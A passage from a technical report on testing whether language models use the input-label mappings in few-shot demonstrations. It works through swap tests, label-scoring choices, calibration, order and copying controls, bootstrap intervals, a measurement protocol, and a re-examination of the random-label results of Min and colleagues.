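An experimenter who tested only favourable reviews would make the opposite mistake. The margins for the label that the demonstrations support would be 2.9 and −0.1, and the two-part formula would give *R* = (2.9 − 0.1) / 2 = 1.4. This is *R* + *r*, because a tendency to repeat the last label looks the same as following the demonstrations. The estimate of *P* would be 1.5, which is *P* + *b*. Unfavourable reviews alone would give 0.2 for *R* and 0.5 for *P*. Averaging over equal numbers of both gives the correct values, 0.8 for *R* and 1.0 for *P*.

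All four terms follow from the four margins. Write *s*₊₋ for the margin with *c* = +1 and *z* = −1, and so on:

*b* = (*s*₊₊ + *s*₊₋ + *s*₋₊ + *s*₋₋) / 4 = (2.9 + 0.1 − 0.7 − 0.3) / 4 = 0.5

*P* = (*s*₊₊ + *s*₊₋ − *s*₋₊ − *s*₋₋) / 4 = (2.9 + 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 4 = 1.0

*R* = (*s*₊₊ − *s*₊₋ − *s*₋₊ + *s*₋₋) / 4 = (2.9 − 0.1 + 0.7 − 0.3) / 4 = 0.8

*r* = (*s*₊₊ − *s*₊₋ + *s*₋₊ − *s*₋₋) / 4 = (2.9 − 0.1 − 0.7 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.6

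In practice each *s* would be an average over many queries, with the same demonstrations in all four cells.

Four terms can reproduce any four numbers, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model works this way. Differences between the classes also affect *b* and *r*. If the demonstrations contribute 1.0 nat on favourable reviews and only 0.6 on unfavourable ones, *R* is their average, 0.8, and half their difference, 0.2, is added to *r*. A large *r* is therefore a reason to look for an order or frequency effect, but doesn't prove that one exists.

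With three or more classes, the two-part formula still works if the margin always compares the query's original label with the one that replaces it. If a rotation turns "negative" into "neutral", the natural margin for a negative news item is "negative" over "neutral", and the swapped margin is "neutral" over "negative". The model's preference for particular words cancels out of *R* for each item, but it cancels out of *P* only when *P* is averaged over all classes with equal weight.

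### Labels of several tokens

On a log scale, a label's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) scores labels this way. It notes that the number of tokens in a label depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same label may be one token for one model and three for another.

Another common method divides the sum by the number of tokens so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on multiple-choice tests. For the largest GPT-3 model, averaging raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on one test of sentence endings and lowered it from 85.2% to 82.8% on a test of cause and effect.

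Averaging a label's log-probability over its tokens distorts the margin in a swap test. Suppose "positive" is one token and "negative" is two, with the second almost certain to follow the first. If "positive" has probability 0.8 and "negative" 0.2, the margin should be 1.39, and reversing the probabilities should make it −1.39. Averaging halves the log-probability of "negative" and gives 0.58 and −1.50 instead. This shrinks the part of the margin that responds to the prompt by a quarter, from 1.39 to 1.04, and adds a spurious bias towards "negative".

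A swap test has little need to correct for a model's bias toward one label. If one label always loses the same number of nats because it is rarer or longer than the other, the loss changes *b* but not *R* or *P*. Holtzman and colleagues propose dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral string, which on the log scale subtracts an estimate of this bias. In a test without demonstrations, this raised a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model's accuracy on film reviews from 54.5% to 80.0%. The correction would matter for a count of answers, but if it is the same for every query, it cancels out of *R* and *P*, even if it differs between the natural and swapped prompts.

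Scoring only a label's first token is sometimes enough. Kossen and colleagues did this for "subjective", which their LLaMA tokenizer splits into "subject" and "ive". Once the label had appeared in the prompt, the model gave "ive" a probability of about 0.9998 after "subject". Without demonstrations, the model might instead continue "subject" as "subject to". Scoring only the first token also fails if two labels begin with the same token.

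Kossen and colleagues warn against ending the prompt with a space after "Label:" or "Answer:". In the demonstrations, the tokenizer joins that space to the label, but at the end of the prompt the space becomes a separate token, so the query no longer matches the demonstrations.

### Probability outside the labels

A model can give probability to synonyms of a label as well as to the label itself. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. Their example is a question about what to use to submerge oneself in water. The listed answer is "whirlpool bath", but "bathtub" is just as sensible and takes some of the probability.

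Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, show that the probability a model assigns outside the listed answers cannot affect its choice if it is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. Even if all of it went to the second answer, the first would still be more probable.

In the first film prompt the gap is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 and the remaining probability is 0.25, so "positive" would lead even if the whole remainder belonged to unfavourable words. After the swap the gap is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, and the remainder is still 0.25. If all of it belonged to words such as "bad" and "poor", the unfavourable answer would lead by 0.55 to 0.45.

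The margin is less certain than the choice. If the remaining 0.25 of the probability all went to one label or the other, the natural margin could lie between 0.41 and 1.73, and the swapped margin, scored for the label that the demonstrations support, between −0.85 and 0.20. *R* could then be anything from −0.22 to 0.97. The lower end is unlikely, since the extra words would have to be unfavourable before the swap and favourable after it, but a quarter of the probability is too much to ignore.

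Demonstrations reduce the problem by showing the model what an answer looks like. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that even one example increased the probability on the listed answers. When models trained on instructions were given two examples and a prompt that listed the options, competition from other wordings could have affected at most 5% of predictions. They also found that higher probability on the listed answers did not always come with higher accuracy.

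Some experimenters add up the probabilities of several wordings of the same answer. *Rule vs. Consequence* compares the total for "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes" with the total for the corresponding negative words. In a swap test, combining capitalised and uncapitalised forms is harmless, but combining synonyms is risky. If the demonstrations use "negative" for praise and "positive" for complaint, the model might use "good" in its ordinary sense or as a synonym for "positive", which would make it a label for complaint.

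Rescaling the label probabilities to add up to 1, as Kossen and colleagues do, leaves the margin unchanged because both probabilities are divided by the same number. But it hides how much probability the labels had in the first place. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.15 give the same margin as 0.0006 and 0.00015, although in the second case the model would almost never give either label. *Why Steering Works* (2026) handles this by computing a second quantity, the log-odds that the model gives either answer at all:

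log [(*p*(A) + *p*(B)) / (1 − *p*(A) − *p*(B))].

For both film prompts this is log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10, so the swap changed the choice between the labels without making the model less likely to use them.

### Invalid answers and missing probabilities

When an experimenter scores written answers, any probability the model gives to text other than the labels shows up as invalid answers, which are especially common without demonstrations. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) includes models that generate text by filling in gaps. In 47 of its 50 conditions without demonstrations, at least 98% of written answers contained neither label, so the study had to estimate the models' prior preferences from their scores instead.

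Dropping invalid answers can make results look better than they are. Krishna Kumar drops them and reports 92.4% accuracy for the Llama model on IMDB film reviews without demonstrations, but 12.2% of the model's answers were invalid. Accuracy would be about 81% if those were all counted as wrong and 93% if they were all counted as right. If a swap makes invalid answers more common, the accuracies before and after it also come from different sets of queries. Mishra and colleagues report invalid answers separately. In their tests of reassigned definitions, about 1% of answers were invalid with 8 or 12 categories and 8.57% with 49.

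If an interface provides no probabilities, the experimenter can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Suppose 100 answers to each film prompt give "positive" 60 times and "negative" 15 times before the swap, and 45 and 30 times after it. The logarithm of each ratio estimates the margin, with a standard error of about

√(1/*n*(A) + 1/*n*(B)),

where *n*(A) and *n*(B) are the two counts. The errors are 0.29 and 0.24 nats, which gives *R* = 0.49 with a standard error of 0.19. That is enough to detect an effect on this review, at a cost of 200 requests.

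Large margins are much harder to measure. Qwen3-4B's natural margin of 5.40 nats corresponds to odds of about 220:1, so there is an almost two in three chance that 100 answers would not include the less likely label at all. The experimenter would then know only that the margin was probably above 3.5 nats. Getting ten answers with the less likely label would take around 2,200 requests. Swapped margins near zero need far fewer requests, but *R* and *P* depend on both margins, so the natural prompts limit their precision.

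Sampling settings also affect the measured margin. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely answers, and for one-token labels a temperature of 0.5 doubles the apparent margin. At temperature zero the model should give the same answer every time, so repeated sampling adds no information. Some interfaces also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which can make a large margin look infinite. Sampling at temperature 1 with no tokens discarded avoids both distortions.

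Asking many queries once each and treating the combined counts as repeated answers to one query does not give the average margin. If half the queries have a margin of 0 and half a margin of 6, the average is 3, but about 75% of the combined answers are "positive", which corresponds to a margin of only 1.1. With one answer per query, it is more accurate to report the share of answers that changed.

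## Controls for order, label frequency, copying and chance variation

A swap changes the mapping, but it also changes the last label before the query and, in unbalanced prompts, the most frequent label. A model can respond to either of these without using the mapping. Its answers also depend on details unrelated to the labels, so a few changed answers may be only weak evidence that it used the mapping.

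### The last label and the most frequent one

Zhao and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model four film reviews as demonstrations and tested it on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. When three positive reviews came first and a negative one last, nearly 90% of the model's answers were "Negative", so the last label influenced the answers more than the most frequent one did. Rearranging the same four demonstrations could raise accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%, and reversing the order of two demonstrations lowered it from 88.5% to 51.3%.

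In a swap test, a model that always repeats the last label in its prompt would change every answer without using the examples' mapping from inputs to labels. The four-margin calculation assigns this behaviour to *r*, as long as the queries come from both classes.

A prompt with one demonstration is especially hard to interpret, because its only label is both the last and the most frequent. Zhao and colleagues often saw accuracy fall when they added a first demonstration, and they traced the fall to the model repeating that demonstration's label. The effect of a single demonstration can also depend on which label it has. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* tested five recent open models on three datasets for judging whether one text follows from another. In 11 of the 15 model-dataset pairs, the best single demonstration was one labelled "follows".

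An order of examples that works well for one model may work poorly for another, so no single order can be assumed to be neutral across models. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version. The ranking of orders for the smallest GPT-3 they tested was almost unrelated to the ranking for the largest, with a correlation of 0.05. Two reviews of each class allow six possible label sequences, and none of these worked well across models.

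It is safer to balance the order. The film prompt at the start of this report has the class sequence positive, negative, negative, positive. A second prompt can use the same four reviews in the sequence negative, positive, positive, negative. Giving each prompt both natural and swapped labels produces four versions:

| Classes of the four reviews | Label assignment | Labels in the prompt | Last label |
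|---|---|---|---|
| +, −, −, + | Natural | positive, negative, negative, positive | positive |
| +, −, −, + | Swapped | negative, positive, positive, negative | negative |
| −, +, +, − | Natural | negative, positive, positive, negative | negative |
| −, +, +, − | Swapped | positive, negative, negative, positive | positive |

Each label assignment now appears once with each last label, so a preference for the last label cancels out. The first and fourth versions have the same label words in the same places, so the sequence of labels can't explain any difference in a model's margin between them.

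### The most recent mapping

Models can also favour the most recent mapping in the prompt, as Kossen and colleagues showed by changing the mapping partway through. One condition used *N* demonstrations with natural labels, then *N* with flipped labels. A second reversed this order, and a third alternated between the two mappings. After 2*N* demonstrations, all three prompts had shown each mapping equally often, so a learner that weighted every demonstration equally would make the same predictions in all three.

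Kossen and colleagues averaged over 500 sets of demonstrations and found that the order of the mappings changed the predictions in almost every combination of model and task. The predictions favoured whichever mapping came last. A preference for the last label word does not explain this well, because both words appear under both mappings. The models must have used the pairing of texts with labels and given more weight to the pairs near the query.

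In a full swap, every demonstration follows the same mapping, so a bias toward the mapping in the most recent demonstrations cannot produce a false effect. It can when only some labels are flipped. If half the labels are flipped and they all come last, the model may seem to have abandoned what it learned in training, while the same number of flips at the start might seem to have almost no effect. Randomizing the positions of the flipped labels in each prompt prevents this, and comparing early flips with late ones measures the bias.

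### Copying a label

The most extreme case of label frequency is a prompt in which every demonstration has the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight demonstrations of this kind. In the main task, a model had to decide whether a short description fitted a dog or a cat. All eight demonstrations had the label "cat", and the test descriptions were all of dogs:

| Model | Accuracy with one shared label | Accuracy with balanced labels |
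|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

For Qwen3-8B, one "dog" label among the eight raised accuracy from 0% to 42%, but the effect depended heavily on its position. A single corrective demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came just before the query, but had no effect when it came first. Since Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, a model that copied the final "dog" would also get 100%. Adding descriptions of cats would show whether the model had recovered the mapping or was copying a different word.

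Liu also replaced the labels with words from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", assigned without a rule. The models placed 42–67% of their probability on these five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". In Pythia-1B, the shared label had reduced the probability of "dog". Replacing the output of three attention layers with their output for a correctly labelled prompt restored 98.4% of that loss.

Demonstrated labels get a large advantage, but other answers remain possible. In the nonsense test, between a third and more than half of the probability went to words outside the demonstrated labels. In a version with four animals, Liu left "dog" out of the demonstrated labels, and Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B still gave it average probabilities of 0.35 and 0.41 when it was the correct answer. Liu's conclusion that models treat the demonstrated labels as an exhaustive list of possible answers is therefore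 too strong.

Liu also argues that the nonsense result contradicts a Bayesian account by Xie and colleagues, in which a model uses the demonstrations to infer a concept it learned in training. On Liu's reasoning, varied nonsense fits no such concept, so the model should fall back on the ordinary meaning of the text and answer "dog". But a Bayesian learner can also infer what kind of words serve as labels. For example, a learner might start out favouring ordinary animal names by a million to one. It expects a nonsense word in a given label position one time in a thousand if the labels are ordinary, and every time if they are made up. Eight nonsense labels multiply the odds in favour of made-up labels by 1,000⁸, or 10²⁴. The learner then favours made-up labels by 10¹⁸ to one and should give "dog" almost no probability.

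Liu also argues that intermediate layers represent the correct answer before later layers override it, and that no Bayesian calculation would do this. However, a Bayesian account describes how the final probabilities depend on the prompt, and many different intermediate steps could produce those probabilities. A system might well identify the animal first and then work out which label the prompt uses for it. The experiments are evidence against a learner that can infer only familiar, meaningful tasks. They don't rule out Bayesian accounts in general, and Liu accepts that examples with the same label are strong evidence for a task whose answer never changes.

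Copying becomes a serious problem in a swap test when the experimenter selects demonstrations by their similarity to the query. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* that the most similar examples often belong to the query's own class. If six of eight demonstrations belong to that class, a model can answer correctly with natural labels by copying the most frequent one. After a swap, copying produces the reversed label, which is also the answer the demonstrations support. Because the most frequent label depends on the query's class when demonstrations are selected this way, copying adds to *R* instead of *r*, and testing both classes doesn't expose it.

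Selecting equal numbers of demonstrations from each class, or using the same balanced set for every query, removes this shortcut. Mishra and colleagues also compare their models with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a text using the labels of the most similar examples, without a language model.

Models also sometimes associate labels with the length of the inputs instead of their content, according to evidence cited in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). If the favourable reviews in a prompt are all long, a model could learn that long reviews are "positive", or "negative" after a swap. If the favourable queries are long too, the model would seem to have learned the labels from the reviewers' opinions of the films. Matching review lengths across the classes prevents this.

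### What calibration corrects

Calibration estimates how much a prompt favours each label and corrects for it. Zhao and colleagues replace the query with a string with no relevant content, such as "N/A". After one of their prompts, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for this string, although the string supports neither label. Like Holtzman and colleagues, they divide each label's probability by its probability for the neutral string. In this example, that subtracts log(0.618/0.382) = 0.48 nats from the margin of "Positive" over "Negative".

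In practice, the calibration averages over three such strings. With four film reviews as demonstrations, it raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's mean accuracy from 59.1% to 79.9% and reduced the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations from 10.2 to 7.8 percentage points.

A query without content belongs to neither class, so in the four-term formula its margin is *b* + *rz*. With the values from the worked example (*b* = 0.5, *P* = 1.0, *R* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.6), it would be 1.1 under natural labels and −0.1 under swapped ones. Half their sum gives *b* and half their difference gives *r*, which makes a cheap check on the estimates from real queries. Subtracting them from the four margins gives:

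| Query | Demonstration labels | Original margin | Calibrated margin | Calibrated with a string that leans negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Natural | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Favourable | Swapped | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfavourable | Natural | −0.7 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Unfavourable | Swapped | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

In the last column, the supposedly empty string shifts the margin by 0.4 nats towards "negative". The correction then pushes every margin too far towards "positive", and the unfavourable query changes its answer after the swap. The share of changed answers rises from zero to a half, although *R* and *P* are 0.8 and 1.0 in every column.

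Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" pushed its answers on sentiment tasks towards the positive class. They also found a bias that comes from the subject matter. When they gave GPT-J random English words, it favoured neither "hate" nor "neutral". When the random words came from a collection of tweets used to test hate-speech detection, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. This bias of 2.9 nats is as large as the whole demonstration-following part for some models in the previous section.

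Domain-context calibration draws random words from the texts to be classified until they make a passage of average length. It repeats this 20 times and averages the model's label probabilities across the passages. Without demonstrations, GPT-J averaged 56.0 out of 100 on three collections of tweets, using a score that weights each class equally. Calibration with an "N/A"-style string lowered this to 30.9, while domain-context calibration raised it to 65.9.

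Calibration subtracts one number from every margin a prompt produces, so it can't correct an effect that differs between queries. Lu and colleagues found that calibration improved accuracy but left large differences between example orders. Kossen and colleagues found that it rarely helped and sometimes made predictions worse, especially when labels had several tokens.

In Liu's tests with a shared label, calibration raised Pythia-1B's score from 0% to 100% on an arithmetic task and from 0% to 60% on the animal task, but did not raise it on a negation task. Liu attributes the remaining 40 points on the animal task to an effect that calibration could not remove. But the same model scored 56% with balanced labels in the comparison of six models, so part of the gap may be ordinary error.

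*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the bias changes with the demonstrations. If the experimenter chooses new demonstrations for every query, each query therefore needs a new estimate, which takes a lot of computation. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes batch calibration, an alternative that estimates the bias from a batch of real queries. In a swap test, the batch needs equal numbers of queries from each class. If 80% of them were favourable, the average margin would contain some of *P* and *R*, and subtracting it would remove part of what the experimenter wants to measure.

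*Beyond Performance* (2024) compares calibration with brief additional training on 16 labelled examples. The training may be a good way to get better labels, but it changes the model's weights, so a swap test run afterwards would measure a different model.

Calibration cancels out of *R* and *P*, so in a swap test it is useful mainly for counts of changed answers. These counts are easier to interpret when reported both with and without calibration.

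### Changes that should not reverse an answer

If a swap changes 18% of a model's answers, the model might be using the mapping, or it might respond this way to any change in the prompt. An experimenter can check by making changes of a similar size that preserve the mapping.

One such change replaces a demonstration with another text of the same class and keeps its label. The new text should resemble the old one, because different text can alter answers considerably even when the demonstrations are correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film-review sentences to change their sentiment, for example changing "can say" to "can't say", and updated the labels so that every demonstration was still correct. With all 32 demonstrations edited, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.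 The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected.

They also replaced demonstrations with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", which reduced accuracy only slightly. The edited reviews themselves therefore seem to have caused the larger drop in accuracy. The models may have learned from so many negated sentences to reverse the apparent sentiment.

The position of the edited reviews also affected scores, but the effect differed between models. With 24 of the 32 reviews edited, Llama-2-7B scored 77.6% when the edited ones came last and 88.2% when they were in random positions. Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest when they came first, at 83.4%, compared with 94.9% for random positions. A test that uses same-class replacements should therefore try them at several positions in the prompt.

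The prompts with balanced orders already provide a second comparison, between different orders of the same demonstrations. A third comparison is to add irrelevant text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

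Accuracy changed much more on individual questions than overall. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy per question rose or fell by an average of 4.6 points, and it fell by 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Mistral Large 3 lost only 3.0 points overall but 53.2 on its worst-affected tenth. Gains on some questions had largely cancelled losses on others. Long and colleagues similarly found that adding demonstrations corrected many wrong answers but spoiled a comparable number of right ones. Unchanged accuracy after an irrelevant change in a swap test is therefore weak evidence that the answers are stable.

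Some of this change would appear even if the added text had no effect. For example, if a model answers a question correctly half the time with or without the irrelevant text, its accuracy on 20 answers with the text and 20 without it will differ by about 13 percentage points on average by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by comparing random samples of answers that all came from the prompt without added text, and subtracted it from their results.

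The same problem affects counts of changed answers in a swap test if the experimenter samples one answer per prompt. In the film example, the rescaled probability of "positive" was 0.80 before the swap and 0.60 after it. Two answers, one sampled from each version, will differ 44% of the time (0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60). But two answers sampled from the first version will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.80 × 0.20), so most of the apparent effect is sampling noise.

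The experimenter can also calculate *R* for a comparison change, using queries of both classes and treating the original prompt as "natural" and the altered one as "swapped". Since the mapping has not changed, any value other than zero comes from the change of text or from noise. Repeating this over many prompts gives a range of values that the real *R* should exceed. Positive and negative values can cancel, so it is best to report their mean absolute value as well as their mean.

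### Resampling prompts as well as queries

Each query should appear with both the natural and the swapped version of the same prompt, so that differences between reviews aren't mistaken for an effect of the labels. Suppose the margin of "positive" over "negative" has a standard deviation of 2 nats across reviews of one class, and its values before and after the swap correlate at 0.8. With pairing, one review's estimate of *R* has a standard deviation of 0.63 nats. If the experimenter used different reviews for the two versions, the standard deviation would be 1.41 nats, and the test would need five times as many reviews for the same precision. Pairing makes *P* somewhat less precise, because *P* depends on the sum of the two margins, where differences between reviews don't cancel.

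The demonstrations are a sample too. A test with one set of four reviews and 1,000 queries can measure precisely what happens after that prompt, but it says little about other prompts. If *D* demonstration sets each appear with the same *Q* queries, the standard error of the average *R* is

√(σ²(sets)/*D* + σ²(queries)/*Q* + σ²(remainder)/(*DQ*)).

Here σ(sets) is the standard deviation of *R* between demonstration sets, σ(queries) is the standard deviation between queries, and the remainder covers variation specific to particular combinations of set and query. If σ(sets) is 0.8 and the other two are 1.0, one set with 1,000 queries gives a standard error of 0.80 nats, though a calculation that treats the queries as the only sample would give 0.04. With 20 sets and 50 queries, which also makes 1,000 combinations, the standard error falls to 0.23 nats.

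Reordering one set of demonstrations does not replace drawing new sets. Lu and colleagues tested 24 orders of each of five sets, 120 runs in all, and calculated their standard deviations over the five sets. *Order Matters* (2025) measures sensitivity to order separately from sensitivity to the choice of demonstrations, which helps an experimenter decide whether to use the next run to test a new order or a new set.

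A bootstrap is a simple way to get an interval for *R*. The experimenter randomly draws as many demonstration sets as the original test had, with replacement, and does the same for queries. They then recalculate *R* from the chosen combinations, keeping each combination's natural and swapped margins together. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Gao and Gao report 95% bootstrap intervals over their 96 pairs of natural and swapped prompts. If every query has its own demonstrations, resampling such pairs covers variation in both queries and demonstrations.

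Liu computes confidence intervals by resampling whole seeds, the numbers that determine each random arrangement of the prompt, so results that share an arrangement stay together. Liu notes that with 10 to 20 seeds, the intervals may be slightly too narrow. This hardly matters for a gap of 80 percentage points, but it could matter for an *R* of 0.2 nats. Liu is less careful in the significance tests for the effect of adding "cat" labels, which treat more than 1,000 observations as independent although many share a seed.

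Kossen and colleagues found a way to test many prompt lengths in a single pass through the model. The model computes a probability for every token in the prompt, including each demonstration's label, so its prediction for the tenth label shows how it does with nine demonstrations. These predictions share most of their text, though, so each prompt should count as one observation.

The most affected queries need to be selected with one set of data and measured with another. The largest measured changes are partly due to noise, so they will usually shrink when measured again. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation between a model's uncertainty about a question and the size of its change when they calculated both from the same answers. The correlation was only 0.21 when they used separate answers for each.

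### When the effect seems to be absent

An *R* that does not differ significantly from zero could mean that the model ignores the demonstrations or that the test was too small. To tell these apart, the experimenter decides in advance how small an effect would be negligible. A swap changes a query's margin by 2*R*, apart from *r*, so when *R* is 0.2 nats, the swap changes the odds between the labels by a factor of about 1.5. If any smaller change would make no practical difference, the negligible range is −0.2 to +0.2 nats.

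An equivalence test then checks whether the whole 90% interval lies between these limits, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. If the estimate is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.15, the interval runs from −0.20 to 0.30. The effect is not significant, but it could be larger than the limit, so the result is inconclusive. With a standard error of 0.08, the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.18, and the experimenter can call the effect negligible. An effect can also be both significant and negligible, for example if the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.10.

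A small *R* means little if the model can't do the task with natural labels either. Kossen and colleagues disregard such cases when they compare label assignments. Their appendix describes adding 1.645 standard errors to a model's average score and checking whether the total exceeds the score expected from guessing. As written, a model that does slightly worse than guessing could pass this check. Subtracting the standard errors would be stricter.

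### A protocol

The following steps are for two classes and a model that provides probabilities:

1. **Set the terms.** Choose the label words and check how the model's tokenizer splits them. Decide which answers count as correct and how small an *R* would be negligible, and write both down before running anything.
2. **Choose the queries.** Take at least 50 from each class, with similar text lengths, and keep them out of the demonstrations.
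3. **Draw the demonstrations.** Draw at least 30 sets with equal numbers from each class and similar lengths. Use every set with every query. If the demonstrations must resemble the query, select equal numbers from each class.
4. **Build four prompts from each set.** Put the demonstrations in one class sequence and in its opposite, then give each sequence natural and swapped labels. Check that the two versions of each sequence differ only in their label words.
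5. **Check that the model can do the task.** Its accuracy with natural labels should be clearly above guessing. If it isn't, try more demonstrations or an easier task. Run the same texts with arbitrary labels, in both directions, to see whether the model can learn a new assignment from them.
6. **Run the swap test.** Record the log-probability of both labels for every query, along with their combined probability. With 30 sets, four prompts and 100 queries, this takes 12,000 evaluations.
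7. **Measure the prompt's own bias.** Replace the query with random words from the dataset, about 20 times for each prompt, and compare the resulting *b* and *r* with those from the real queries.
8. **Run the comparison changes.** Replace one demonstration with a similar text of the same class, and in a separate run add an irrelevant passage. If the answers are sampled, also repeat the unchanged prompt.
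9. **Calculate the scores.** Work out *b*, *P*, *R* and *r* for each demonstration set, and the share of answers that change to the label the demonstrations support. Calculate *R* for the comparison changes in the same way, including the change of order from step 4.
10. **Calculate the intervals.** Resample demonstration sets and queries together, at least 5,000 times, keeping all four prompts from a set together.
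11. **Classify the result.** Attribute an effect to the mapping only if the 95% interval for *R* excludes zero and *R* is clearly larger than the values from the comparison changes. Call it negligible if the 90% interval lies within the limits from step 1. If neither holds, add demonstration sets before adding queries, unless the queries vary more.
12. **Report enough for someone else to check.** Give the full prompts, the model version, the random seeds, the numbers of sets and queries, and the results for each set. Include the runs in which the model failed the task with natural labels.

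## Why random labels seemed not to matter

In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that performance hardly fell. They concluded that models make little use of how the labels are paired with the texts. Later experiments found much larger losses, some of them with one of the same models and mostly the same datasets. The original models are long out of date, but the dispute still matters because a small average effect can result from a weak test as well as from the pairings having little influence.

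### The original experiment

Min and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They scored each model in two ways and counted each combination separately, so they report 12 models. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, normally with 16 demonstrations per prompt and five sets of demonstrations. Limited resources restricted them to six datasets and three sets of demonstrations for GPT-3 and the 13-billion-parameter fairseq model.

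The two scoring methods are called direct and channel. Direct scoring is the method used so far in this report, in which the model reads a text and the experimenter compares the probabilities of the labels. Channel scoring puts the label before the text, in the demonstrations as well as the query, and compares how probable the text is after each label. It relies on Bayes' rule,

*p*(label | text) ∝ *p*(text | label) × *p*(label).

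If the labels are equally likely beforehand, the best label is the one that makes the text most probable. Suppose the words of the tearful film review have a total log-probability of −38 after "positive" and −40 after "negative". Channel scoring then chooses "positive" by 2 nats. The model never has to produce a label, so the label can't lose probability to other wordings such as "good".

The researchers reported accuracy for multiple-choice questions and macro-F1 for classification. The F1 score for a class combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct and the share of the class's items that the model finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores with equal weight for each class, so a model can't get a high score by always choosing the most common label.

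Random labels lowered the average score by 0 to 5 points, depending on the model and scoring method. The mean drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The drop was smallest for MetaICL, at 0.1 to 0.9 points. MetaICL is a version of GPT-2 Large with extra training on many tasks presented as demonstrations.

On nine of the datasets, the researchers also varied the share of correct labels. Even with every label wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of the improvement from demonstrations in classification and 100% in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice, but in classification it lost nearly 10 points, though it still did better than with no demonstrations.

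Random labels also caused only a small drop with different numbers of demonstrations and with prompts written for each task. As the number of demonstrations varied, the drop was usually between 0.8 and 1.6 points, but it was 4.4 points in classification with four demonstrations.

Min and colleagues give some reasons for caution about these averages. In a footnote, they say that direct GPT-2, GPT-J and fairseq 6.7B were not significantly better than random guessing on many of the classification datasets. Random labels could hardly lower the models' scores on those datasets. They also report a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on Financial Phrasebank, a set of sentences from financial news, and noticeable losses on a few hate-speech datasets.

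### What the demonstrations still supplied

If the pairing of texts and labels contributed so little, something else in the demonstrations had to explain why they helped. To find it, Min and colleagues kept the labels random and changed one other feature at a time.

Replacing the demonstration texts with unrelated sentences from a news collection usually lowered scores by another 3 to 16 points. Direct GPT-J did worse on multiple choice with these demonstrations than with none. Direct MetaICL was the exception and hardly changed.

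Replacing the label words with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under direct scoring but by at most 2 under channel scoring. The researchers suggest that seeing the possible labels helps in direct scoring because the model must produce one, whereas a channel model is given the label.

The layout mattered too. When demonstrations contained only texts or only labels, scores were close to those without demonstrations, or lower. In classification, direct MetaICL kept 95% of its improvement from demonstrations when the prompt paired random news sentences with random labels from the correct set. That prompt still showed that a text comes first and one of a few labels follows, even though the texts and pairings themselves were no help.

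Another test used the query as the text of every demonstration and paired it with random labels. This did worse than most of the other versions, even though the text was highly relevant. The researchers think the model treated the repeated text as part of the separator between demonstrations.

All these tests used prompts in which the pairing between inputs and labels was already broken. They show what helps a model when it can't learn the mapping from the prompt, but they don't show that the mapping is useless when the prompt contains it.

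*Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, published a few months later, ran the complementary test, replacing the label words with letters, numbers or random words but using the same replacement throughout for each class. On eight datasets, these prompts worked better than prompts that assigned the real label words at random. Models could therefore use the mapping from inputs to labels when the words gave them little help, which the original tests could not have shown.

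### What the average concealed

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* repeated the random-label experiment on 17 classification datasets, again with 16 demonstrations and five draws. It used accuracy instead of macro-F1 and mainly direct scoring. These are some of its results for GPT-J, in per cent:

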